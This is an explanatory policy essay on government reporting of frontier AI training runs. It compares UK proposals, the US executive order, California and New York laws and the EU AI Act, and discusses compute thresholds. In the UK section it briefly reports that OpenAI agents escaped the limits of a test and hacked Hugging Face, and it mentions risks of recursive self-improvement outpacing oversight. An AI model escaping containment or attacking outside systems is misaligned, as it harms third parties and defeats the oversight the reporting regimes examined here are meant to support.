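# Reporting frontier AI training runs to government: the UK's emerging processes and proposals for compute reporting

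## What a training-run report is and why governments asked for one

A training-run report is a document in which an AI developer tells a government about one model it is building. The developer submits a first version before training begins and adds to it during training, at release and afterwards. Under most proposals, it covers the amount of computing power, the chips and their location, the training data, the model's expected abilities, and the precautions against harm. Very few companies would write one, because the idea applies to frontier AI, which the UK government, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

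British officials raised the possibility of a training-run report in March 2023, and two researchers gave the document its name that June. In October, the government included a version of it in a list of suggested safety practices, which had no legal force. Other governments later imposed binding duties.

### Training runs and compute

A general-purpose model consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A program sets the weights by giving the model an example, measuring how far the output is from the target, adjusting the weights to reduce the error, and repeating this for billions or trillions of examples. The training run is this whole computation, up to the final weights.

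Training has two stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model a huge and varied collection of text, images or audio to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, says this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the base model. They may train it on a narrower set of examples, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). They usually alternate between this training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

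Post-training used to be a small part of training. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Since then, developers have come to rely on reasoning training, synthetic data and other methods that can also use a lot of compute. A report that stopped at the end of pre-training would now miss much of what makes a model capable.

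In these reports, compute means the amount of calculation that goes into a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip or group of chips can calculate.

For example, suppose a developer trains a model using 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The largest runs probably passed that level in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, on the legal blog Inside Privacy. If the developer has 50,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, their combined speed is 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and the run takes five million seconds, or about 58 days. Using half as many chips would halve the speed and extend the run to about 116 days, but it would still use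 10²⁶ FLOP and should still produce much the same model.

People easily confuse "FLOPs", meaning floating-point operations, with "FLOPS", meaning floating-point operations per second. "Compute" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the number of operations, the speed of a processor, or the hardware itself. If an official asked a developer for its "compute" without naming a unit, the developer could honestly give three different answers.

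### What a developer knows in advance

A two-month training run on 50,000 chips has to be planned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Before the run, the developer has to arrange a building, a power supply and the chips, which it either owns or rents from a compute provider. Its staff also have to collect the training data, filter out harmful material and remove duplicates before the model trains on it.

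Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone built on this in their June 2023 post *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, which gave the training-run report its name. They pointed out that AI companies already hold the information about their computing infrastructure, because they must plan and budget for it when they design a model. A developer could therefore copy much of a first report from existing plans: the number and type of chips, the site, the provider and the duration. Lawyers and security staff would still want to review the report before it was sent, but the developer wouldn't have to gather new information.

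Capabilities are different because a developer can't observe them before the model exists. It can estimate them by testing earlier models, or by training small versions of the new one and extrapolating. A report written before training therefore contains both plans, which an official can later compare with what happened, and forecasts, which may be wrong even if the developer made them in good faith.

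### The case for asking before training

The central argument for reporting is that developers know far more about their models than governments do. They know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how the models performed on internal tests, and they keep much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets. Outsiders can't close the gap by repeating the work because it is too expensive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the cost of developing the leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if that continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

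Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, call this an "information deficit" and cite as one effect that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models (the general-purpose models on which other products run). They add that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technologies and financial regulators get privileged access to new products. They also expect reporting to change developers' behaviour, because a company that must show its safety tests to outsiders has a reason to run good ones. Several of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so the case for reporting has come from within the industry as well as from its critics.

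Once a model is on sale, a government can learn a lot about it from users' complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors' analysis. Kwon and Casper (2026) acknowledge this in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, but point out that none of this scrutiny happens while a company uses a model only internally. Employees may work with versions that lack the usual refusals, and may let the model read private code or launch training runs. Regulators face a circular problem with such models, because they need information to know where oversight is needed, but need oversight to get that information.

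Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols before testing starts. The comparison is good support for early visibility but weaker support for early approval, because regulators in older industries can often hold a product to a measurable standard of reliability, and computer scientists can't yet assure that for AI models.

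Harm can also come before release. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The UK government warned in 2023 that developing a high-risk system could lead to harm if someone stole it, if it leaked or if something went wrong during internal use. A stolen copy may be more dangerous than the released version, because developers add some safeguards late in the process. A report at release comes too late to help prevent these harms, but a report before training gives officials a chance to ask about security before there is a model to steal.

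Reports also give governments advance notice. Mulani and Whittlestone thought policymaking after the launch of ChatGPT had been hasty and panicked, and pointed to the reactions of privacy regulators and education officials. They wanted reports at least a month before training and again at least a month before release. In the 58-day example, a government told a month before training would have about three months' warning before release even if the developer skipped post-training, and more in practice. Testers could use that time to prepare evaluations for the abilities the developer expects. Security agencies and the people who run schools could consider how those abilities would affect them.

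All this assumes that the developer has something useful to tell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats unequal information and gaps in scientific understanding as separate problems, and reporting helps mainly with the first. If nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do, even a developer that shares everything it knows will pass on its own uncertainty. That seems a reason to read developers' forecasts with care, but the facts about chips, data and dates are still worth having.

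A more awkward objection is that a company that must report the results of its dangerous-capability tests might run fewer of them. To address this, Mulani and Whittlestone suggested assurances about how the government could use the information, possibly including some protection from liability.

### From the white paper to Bletchley

The UK's part in this began in March 2023, when the government published a white paper on AI regulation, setting out its plans and inviting comment. It planned to leave AI to existing regulators, each in its own field. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fitted this plan badly because they were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit. Even so, ministers thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" and worried about stifling innovation.

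As an example, the government suggested that it could monitor the compute developers used to train foundation models, which is easier to assess than data or talent. This "could involve statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain ...". The suggestion appeared in a boxed case study, with no threshold and no list of what to report. The government also noted that the measure would reveal less about who had powerful models if development became more open-source. In a consultation question, it then asked whether respondents agreed that measuring compute was a potential tool for governing these models.

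On 12 June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that three leading AI companies would voluntarily give the government early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone published their proposal the same week on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They had interviewed policy researchers, civil servants and staff at AI companies, and concluded that the government had a "foresight gap", meaning that it couldn't anticipate advances in AI. They cited the white paper's sentence about statutory reporting, but proposed a voluntary pilot in which companies would report on capability tests and compute to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, which was then the government's AI policy unit. One of their worries about compulsory reporting was that companies might share less information, and that its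 quality might be worse.

Mulani and Whittlestone argued that a government with access to a model would still need a report, because officials lacked the staff or expertise to run some of the tests themselves and because some facts about a model can't be learned by using it. The amount of compute used to train it is one example. A report can also arrive before training ends, when there is no finished model to access.

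In September 2023 the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the same day the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* to give readers something to compare those policies with. The international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park opened five days later.

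### The status and structure of the 2023 paper

Following the paper is voluntary, although much of it consists of instructions ("share", "report", "inform"). The UK government described it as a "potential menu for a very small number of AI organisations" and wrote that nobody should read it as "government policy that must be enacted". The government did not recommend any particular combination of measures, and accepted that some might prove technically infeasible or undesirable.

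The paper is also getting old. The government expected to update the list regularly, but the paper's web page shows no update since the day of publication and carries a notice linking it to the Sunak Conservative government, which Labour replaced in July 2024. The paper is still useful as an early and fairly detailed account of what a state might want to know about a training run, but it does not show what the present British government requires.

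The menu has nine processes. The first is responsible capability scaling, which means deciding in advance what level of risk would make a company add safeguards or stop. Six more come from commitments that many leading companies had made in July 2023:

- model evaluations and red teaming (testing a model by attacking it)
- model reporting and information sharing
- security controls, including for model weights
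- a reporting structure for vulnerabilities
- identifiers of AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI

The government added two of its own, preventing and monitoring misuse, and controls and audits on training data.

Training-run reports belong under model reporting and information sharing, which contains three practices:

1. Developers share general information about how they assess and manage risk, whichever model is concerned.
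2. Developers share information about certain frontier models before training, during training and before deployment.
3. Developers give different information to different parties, such as governments, other AI companies, independent evaluators, users and the public.

The second practice is effectively a training-run report. In the GovAI version, Mulani and Whittlestone wanted reports so that officials could anticipate developments. The UK government also wanted the developer to justify, before training, why the run did not pose an unacceptable risk. That is a heavier demand because officials then have to judge whether the justification is sound.

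The paper does not specify which authorities would receive the reports. It refers throughout to "relevant government authorities", and the government conceded that these might still be under development. Sunak had announced an AI Safety Institute only the day before, and its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), went to Parliament in November. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests models but is not a regulator.

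## Which governments can require a report

Any government can ask a company for a training-run report, but it needs a law to require one. In early December 2026 the UK had no such law. The US federal government had used a Cold War statute to demand reports, then dropped the demand after less than 15 months. California had a law in force, but most of its duties begin when a developer releases a model. The European Union came closest to requiring training-run reports, because a developer there may have to notify the authorities before training has finished.

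| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Must the developer give notice of a training run? | Must it give a compute figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 | Revoked in January 2025 | Yes, while the order lasted | For clusters, yes; for models, if officials asked |
| California | SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No |
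| New York | RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | No |
| European Union | AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Yes, once it knows the model will cross the compute threshold | Yes, in documents that officials can demand |
| United Kingdom | None | Voluntary requests only | No | No |

### The American order of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three days after the British government published its menu of safety practices. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from two groups. The first was companies that were developing the most capable models or showed an intention to do so. They had to report any training under way or planned, how they were protecting it against intruders, who owned and held the model's weights, how they guarded those weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests.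 The second group was anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster. They had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

Like the British paper, the order covered training at the planning stage, but it had the force of law. Its legal authority came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 of the Act allows the government to collect information from companies about the country's industrial base. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Commerce Department already used this power to survey manufacturers and their suppliers.

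Because Biden used an existing statute, he didn't need a vote in Congress to issue the order, and the next president wouldn't need one to undo it. Critics objected that Congress had passed the Act to secure supplies of goods for defence, not to supervise software research. The department answered that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government had to know who was making them and whether they were reliable.

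In September 2024, after a pilot survey earlier that year, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting routine. Each quarter, a company would tell the bureau whether it was carrying out a training run above a set amount of compute or acquiring a cluster above a set size, or planned to do either within the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. A company that had reported such activity and then stopped it would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to declare.

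The questions would cover the subjects in Biden's order: training activity and its security, the ownership and protection of weights, and the results of red-team tests. The bureau also reserved the right to ask about anything else relevant to a model's safety and reliability or to national security. Officials would therefore learn little more from the first notice than that a run was coming, and would get most of the details from the companies' answers. They could change their questions as training methods changed without writing a new rule, but companies couldn't be sure in advance which records they would need.

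The fixed quarterly deadline also meant that a company could start training before its first notice was due. A company that decided by early April to start training in September would have had to tell the bureau by 15 April, more than four months ahead. But if it decided in May and started on 1 July, its first notice would not have been due until 15 July, when a 58-day run would already have been a quarter finished.

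The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and thought that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds. If all 15 reported, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. An agency has some reason to understate the burden of its own paperwork, but even if the estimate was too low by a factor of ten, each company would have needed only about two full-time staff, a very small expense compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

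Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the bureau never finalized the rule. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order the same reports again if Congress keeps renewing the Act. Most of it would otherwise expire.

### State laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a developer to write a safety plan before it started to train a very large model, and to send a redacted copy to the state's attorney general. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

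A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

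One duty in SB 53 does apply before a model's release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, a large developer must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. This partly addresses a concern that Toh (2026) raised in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. But a company can use a model internally only once it exists, so officials in California could learn of a new system some months before the public does and still have had no warning of the training run that produced it.

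SB 53 uses compute only to decide who is covered. The law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than a set amount of compute, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Developers therefore have to work out how much compute a model takes, but they don't have to report the figure to anyone.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, described California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. The approach is meant to produce evidence for later policy, because legislating too early may fix bad rules in place and waiting may leave people exposed. On that reasoning, the lack of any notice before training is a weakness, because the evidence arrives after the company has made the choices that officials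 might have wanted to understand. The report itself treated SB 53 as incomplete, saying that California would need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents and to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will not require developers to announce training runs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Ziosi and the Carnegie co-authors also counted Illinois among the states with a similar framework inspired by SB 53. Laws of this kind do not give officials advance notice of training.

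These state laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and in November 2026 the Carnegie group was still publishing detailed advice on how to implement SB 53. But Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one.

### Bills in Congress and Amodei's principles

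Federal legislation had largely stalled by late 2026, Stanton reported in Newsweek (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Members of Congress had introduced several bills, but their main duties concerned incidents, audits and tests.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department after discovering a dangerous capability, a security breach or a safety incident. The department would decide which models were covered and would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Developers would again have a federal duty to report to the Commerce Department, as they did under Biden. But they would have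 to report only after finding a problem, so a training run in which they found none would go unreported.

The best-known provision of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would instead require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed that provision in September 2026, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. An auditor might well examine a developer's training records, but that would not give the government notice of the next training run or a compute figure.

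Anthropic had published its own proposal in June. Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and let the government block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. Compute and company size would determine who had to comply. As in California, a developer would need to know how much compute it had used, but the government would have power over the release.

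The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), examined another American framework, which would require a test before release. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would run the test but could not block the release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Early reports would help, because an agency that first learns of a model a month before its release may not have time to finish testing it.

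Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November 2026. He had already written in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then set out five elements for federal legislation:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, meaning outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's
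- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people
- pacing the frontier of AI as a whole

The five do not include a notice to government before training. For risk assessment, Amodei started from requirements that Anthropic had long supported for commercially released models. Some of those requirements are already in SB 53. Embedded evaluators would see far more than any form could include, such as plans for the next run, but they would be independent experts, not government officials.

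The last two elements would be hard to enforce without something like a training-run report. No agency can apply a speed limit to AI development unless it knows what each company is training, when the run began and how much of the work AI systems are doing. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, singled out the speed limit as the essay's most novel idea. If Congress took it up, it would probably have to add a reporting duty, which isn't on Amodei's list.

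Whether Congress will take it up is uncertain. Democrats gain control of both houses in January 2027 and their leaders have called for a bill, but Stanton noted that the White House could be unreceptive. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* in the conservative National Review, reported that Amodei's proposals had met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

### The European Union

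The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Its rules for these models began to apply in August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation and hand it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Providers of the largest models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

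Article 52 of the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission when a model meets the compute threshold for systemic risk, or when the provider learns that it will. The Act's preamble gives the same reason that Mulani and Whittlestone had relied on, which is that companies plan their compute in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. A separate annex requires the technical documentation to include the training time and the compute used in training, usually as a number of operations.

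The AI Act is the only measure in force that applies to a training run in progress and obliges a developer to produce a compute figure. It still requires less than the report that the UK government described in 2023. The early notice has to show that the model meets the threshold, but the provider doesn't have to justify the run, forecast dangerous abilities or wait for an answer before starting.

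The Act's preamble also excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A developer that trained a model purely to speed up its own research might therefore argue that it had no obligations under the Act. Kwon and Casper's work suggests that outsiders know least about this kind of internal use.

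Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's main proposal to amend the Act, the "digital omnibus" of November 2025, was mainly meant to give companies more time to meet the separate rules on high-risk AI systems. It would have left the basic duties on general-purpose models in place.

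Many developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but have to show it in some other way.

The scope of a binding duty can still be unclear. The Act defines a "serious incident" as one involving an AI system, meaning a finished product, but the duty to report incidents at this level falls on the provider of the underlying model. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that relying only on the wording of that definition would risk defeating the purpose of the duty. It supported a broader reading partly by citing the code of practice, which independent experts helped to draft. The argument seems sound, but a company facing a large fine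 would have good reason to contest it. The duty to give notice of a training run is clearer, because it is easier to determine whether a run will cross a compute threshold than whether an event counts as an incident.

### The United Kingdom

Labour came to power in July 2024 with a manifesto promise of binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That month's King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for Parliament, repeated the intention more cautiously. Ministers then put off the bill and never introduced it.

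Members of Parliament already had evidence that voluntary arrangements were falling short. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported before the 2024 election that the AI Safety Institute had been unable to access some developers' models for pre-release testing, which was supposed to be a focus of its work. The committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused access, since refusing would break the agreement they had made at the Bletchley summit.

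The question came up again in the summer of 2026, after several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The House of Commons letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and pointed out that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation.

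In a letter on 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, the minister promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but said the government would not rely on law alone (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

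The government then turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and deals mainly with the digital security of essential services such as energy, health and data centres. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne's committee announced that it would examine the protections proposed under the bill and companies' processes for safety testing and incident reporting. In mid-October the government tabled a new clause.

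In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece opposing the clause, Smith (2026) wrote that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. According to Smith, a developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith complained that ministers had introduced these powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament perhaps one day to examine them.

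On that description, the clause would let officials investigate and demand information once they knew which project to ask about, but it would not oblige a developer to tell them about a planned run. Officials would learn from regular reports about projects they had no reason to ask about.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The committee's 11 members come from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties. They praised the AI Security Institute but warned that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

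The committee listed ten gaps in the British system, two of which are directly relevant to training-run reports. Gap IV is the lack of sufficient controls on training, containment and the internal use of models before release. Gap V is the lack of evidence, before release, that a model is safe. A report before training would be a natural first step towards closing gap IV, since the government can't control a training run it doesn't know about. It would do less for gap V, which requires test results from a trained model. Thorough safety evidence for every release would close gap V but could still leave the government unaware of what companies were training.

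A select committee can only recommend laws. Twelve days after the report appeared, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles to begin an international discussion ahead of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the principles were human control at every level, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good". The transparency principle would require developers to be open about what they know and to report incidents rapidly. Burnham also quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose staff believed, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

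None of the four principles committed the government to a bill, and on 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea of one. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Press Association).

### Would a law cost Britain access?

American and Chinese companies make the most advanced models. Reynolds's main argument was that if these companies responded to British regulation by keeping their newest models out of the country, British businesses, public services and the people defending them against cyberattacks would fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reported that Reynolds opposed legally requiring independent tests before release. He also thought that no country could pass such a law alone, and that having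 rules but no companies to regulate would be as bad as having all the companies but no rules.

Officials worry specifically that a new regulator could lead the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American systems, according to Constantin, who cited The Guardian. That access is valuable. The institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours, which the government could not have learned from a compute figure in a report. Britain would be worse off if a legal duty to report brought in a few pages of facts but ended this kind of testing.

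Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures show that companies do sometimes hold models back, but not that a reporting law would cause them to. The UK had no law on frontier AI, so its delays must have other causes. The EU had a binding Act with large fines and still got 89% of releases without a delay. Its rate was four percentage points higher than the UK's, and some of that difference may come from other European laws, such as those on privacy.

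Reynolds was answering calls for compulsory testing and for laws to slow or regulate frontier AI, and his argument is much stronger against those than against a duty to report. A compulsory test before release can delay a launch if the testers are slow, whereas a report before training arrives months earlier and the company can carry on while officials read it. His argument would be weaker still if Parliament required only a copy of what a developer already sends to the European Commission, because that would give a company little new reason to stay out of Britain.

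Byrne replied, in Constantin's summary, that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This answers the point about jurisdiction fairly well. The business committee accepted that most of the leading developers are outside the UK's legal reach, but a company that wants British customers has a reason to accept British conditions. The EU's Act works in much the same way. Parliament could even make an early report a condition of later sale, so that a developer in California would have to file before training a model it hoped to sell in Britain.

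Britain has less leverage than the EU because its market is much smaller, and a company might decide to forgo British sales for a few months. A condition of sale would also miss any model that a developer never meant to sell. Byrne's answer shows that Britain could pass such a law, but not how companies would respond.

### Requests and duties

With voluntary reporting, a government can begin at once, change its questions when it likes, and ask for sensitive material that a company's lawyers might fight over if the request were a legal demand. Mulani and Whittlestone preferred a voluntary pilot partly for this reason. But voluntary reporting depends on goodwill, and a company may be least willing to report when it has something awkward to disclose. At the hearing on 30 November, Byrne reminded Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published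 about it. Anthropic had given that evaluator access voluntarily, and has been more open to outside scrutiny than most of its competitors are required to be.

A request also puts companies that cooperate at a disadvantage. A developer that answers fully uses staff time and takes some risk with its secrets, while a competitor that ignores the letter does neither. A law removes that disadvantage, which may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have supported federal mandates. A mandate might also suit them because large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, but this is a minor worry if the duty is limited to a dozen or so of the biggest developers.

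The case for a law seems stronger for basic facts about a training run than for access to unreleased models. Companies can supply these facts easily, and officials need them from every company, because one missing developer could be the one that matters. Access requires people to work together over weeks, and a company that co-operates only under orders can make that work very slow. A government could reasonably require the report by law and continue to negotiate for access.

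### Detailed rules or broad principles

Legislators who choose a law must still decide how detailed to make it. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal was detailed, with quarterly dates, numerical thresholds and fixed times for reply. Byrne's committee suggested a much broader statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, as one of five approaches that might be needed together. SB 53 is between the two, because it requires developers to publish a framework but gives them wide freedom over its contents.

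Broad reporting duties stay current longer than narrow ones. A form that asked only about pre-training would now be out of date, because developers have come to rely more on post-training. A duty to give officials a fair account of the whole training run would still cover both. But a broad duty leaves room for dispute about what it requires. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote that pinning down undefined terms in the American framework "is what determines whether anything is enforceable".

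A training-run report can ask some questions in exact terms and others more broadly. The number of operations, the type of chip, the site and the start date have definite answers, so a government can specify exactly what a company must report and prove that an answer is false. Whether a planned model poses an acceptable risk is a matter of judgement, and a detailed form would probably encourage companies to fill it in without thinking carefully about the risk. Legislators could put the duty to report in the statute and let an agency revise the questions, much as the Commerce Department planned to do.

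A government that requires reports also needs staff to read them. In the October speech, Narayan recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills and factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until 1833, when it created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Frontier AI is a far smaller field, with roughly five labs by the Institute for Security and Technology's count. An office receiving their reports could be small, but its staff would need to know enough about training to notice when a figure looked wrong.

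## Which training runs to report, and when

AI companies train models constantly, but most runs are small experiments to test an idea or a dataset, and officials would learn little from a report on every one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that only a few companies would be capable of frontier training runs in the coming years, and that they would attempt them only once or twice a year. A reporting duty needs a trigger that picks out those few runs before training starts, when the developer has a plan and a budget but no model to test.

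### Compute thresholds

Most governments that have legislated on frontier AI use a compute threshold, sometimes with a second test. The UK government's 2023 paper does not set a numerical compute threshold.

| Measure | Training compute above | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission can designate smaller models |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None |
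| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Heavier duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million |
| UK paper of 2023 | No number | The model matches or exceeds the most advanced models |

The 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would take 58 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. In the same time, 5,000 of those chips would reach 10²⁵, and 50 would reach 10²³. The American threshold for biological models was therefore low enough to include some university laboratories. It was set so low because models trained on DNA or protein sequences are much smaller than chatbots but might still help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

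Belfield put the compute for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of the threshold in Biden's order. The order targeted the generation of models after GPT-4, while the EU's threshold also covered models of GPT-4's size.

Belfield explained that governments use compute as a proxy for capability and risk because developers often learn a model's abilities too late, while accepting that regulating by capability and risk would be more direct. Using compute also keeps the burden on companies that can afford it, since any company that can pay for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP can also pay staff to report it.

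Training compute is an imperfect proxy for how dangerous a model is. A reporting threshold based on compute can capture a very large run that produces a mediocre model and miss a small specialised model that is dangerous. A company can also plan a run to finish just below the threshold.

The EU's threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ after considering factors such as its training data, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. This flexibility corrects some of the errors of a compute threshold, but it does little to provide early warning, because most of that evidence appears only once the model exists.

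### Expected capability

A capability trigger would apply to any model that the developer expects to have certain abilities, regardless of how much compute is used to train it. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed including new models that were either especially compute-intensive or especially general in their capabilities, but they set no figure for either. They quoted an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted governments to have more insight into companies training "above a certain level of capability".

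The UK government's definition of frontier AI is also based on capability, but relative to other models. To apply it before training, a developer would have to compare a model that doesn't exist yet with its competitors' best models, some of which may be unreleased. Two honest developers with the same plan could reach different answers, and an official would struggle to prove either wrong.

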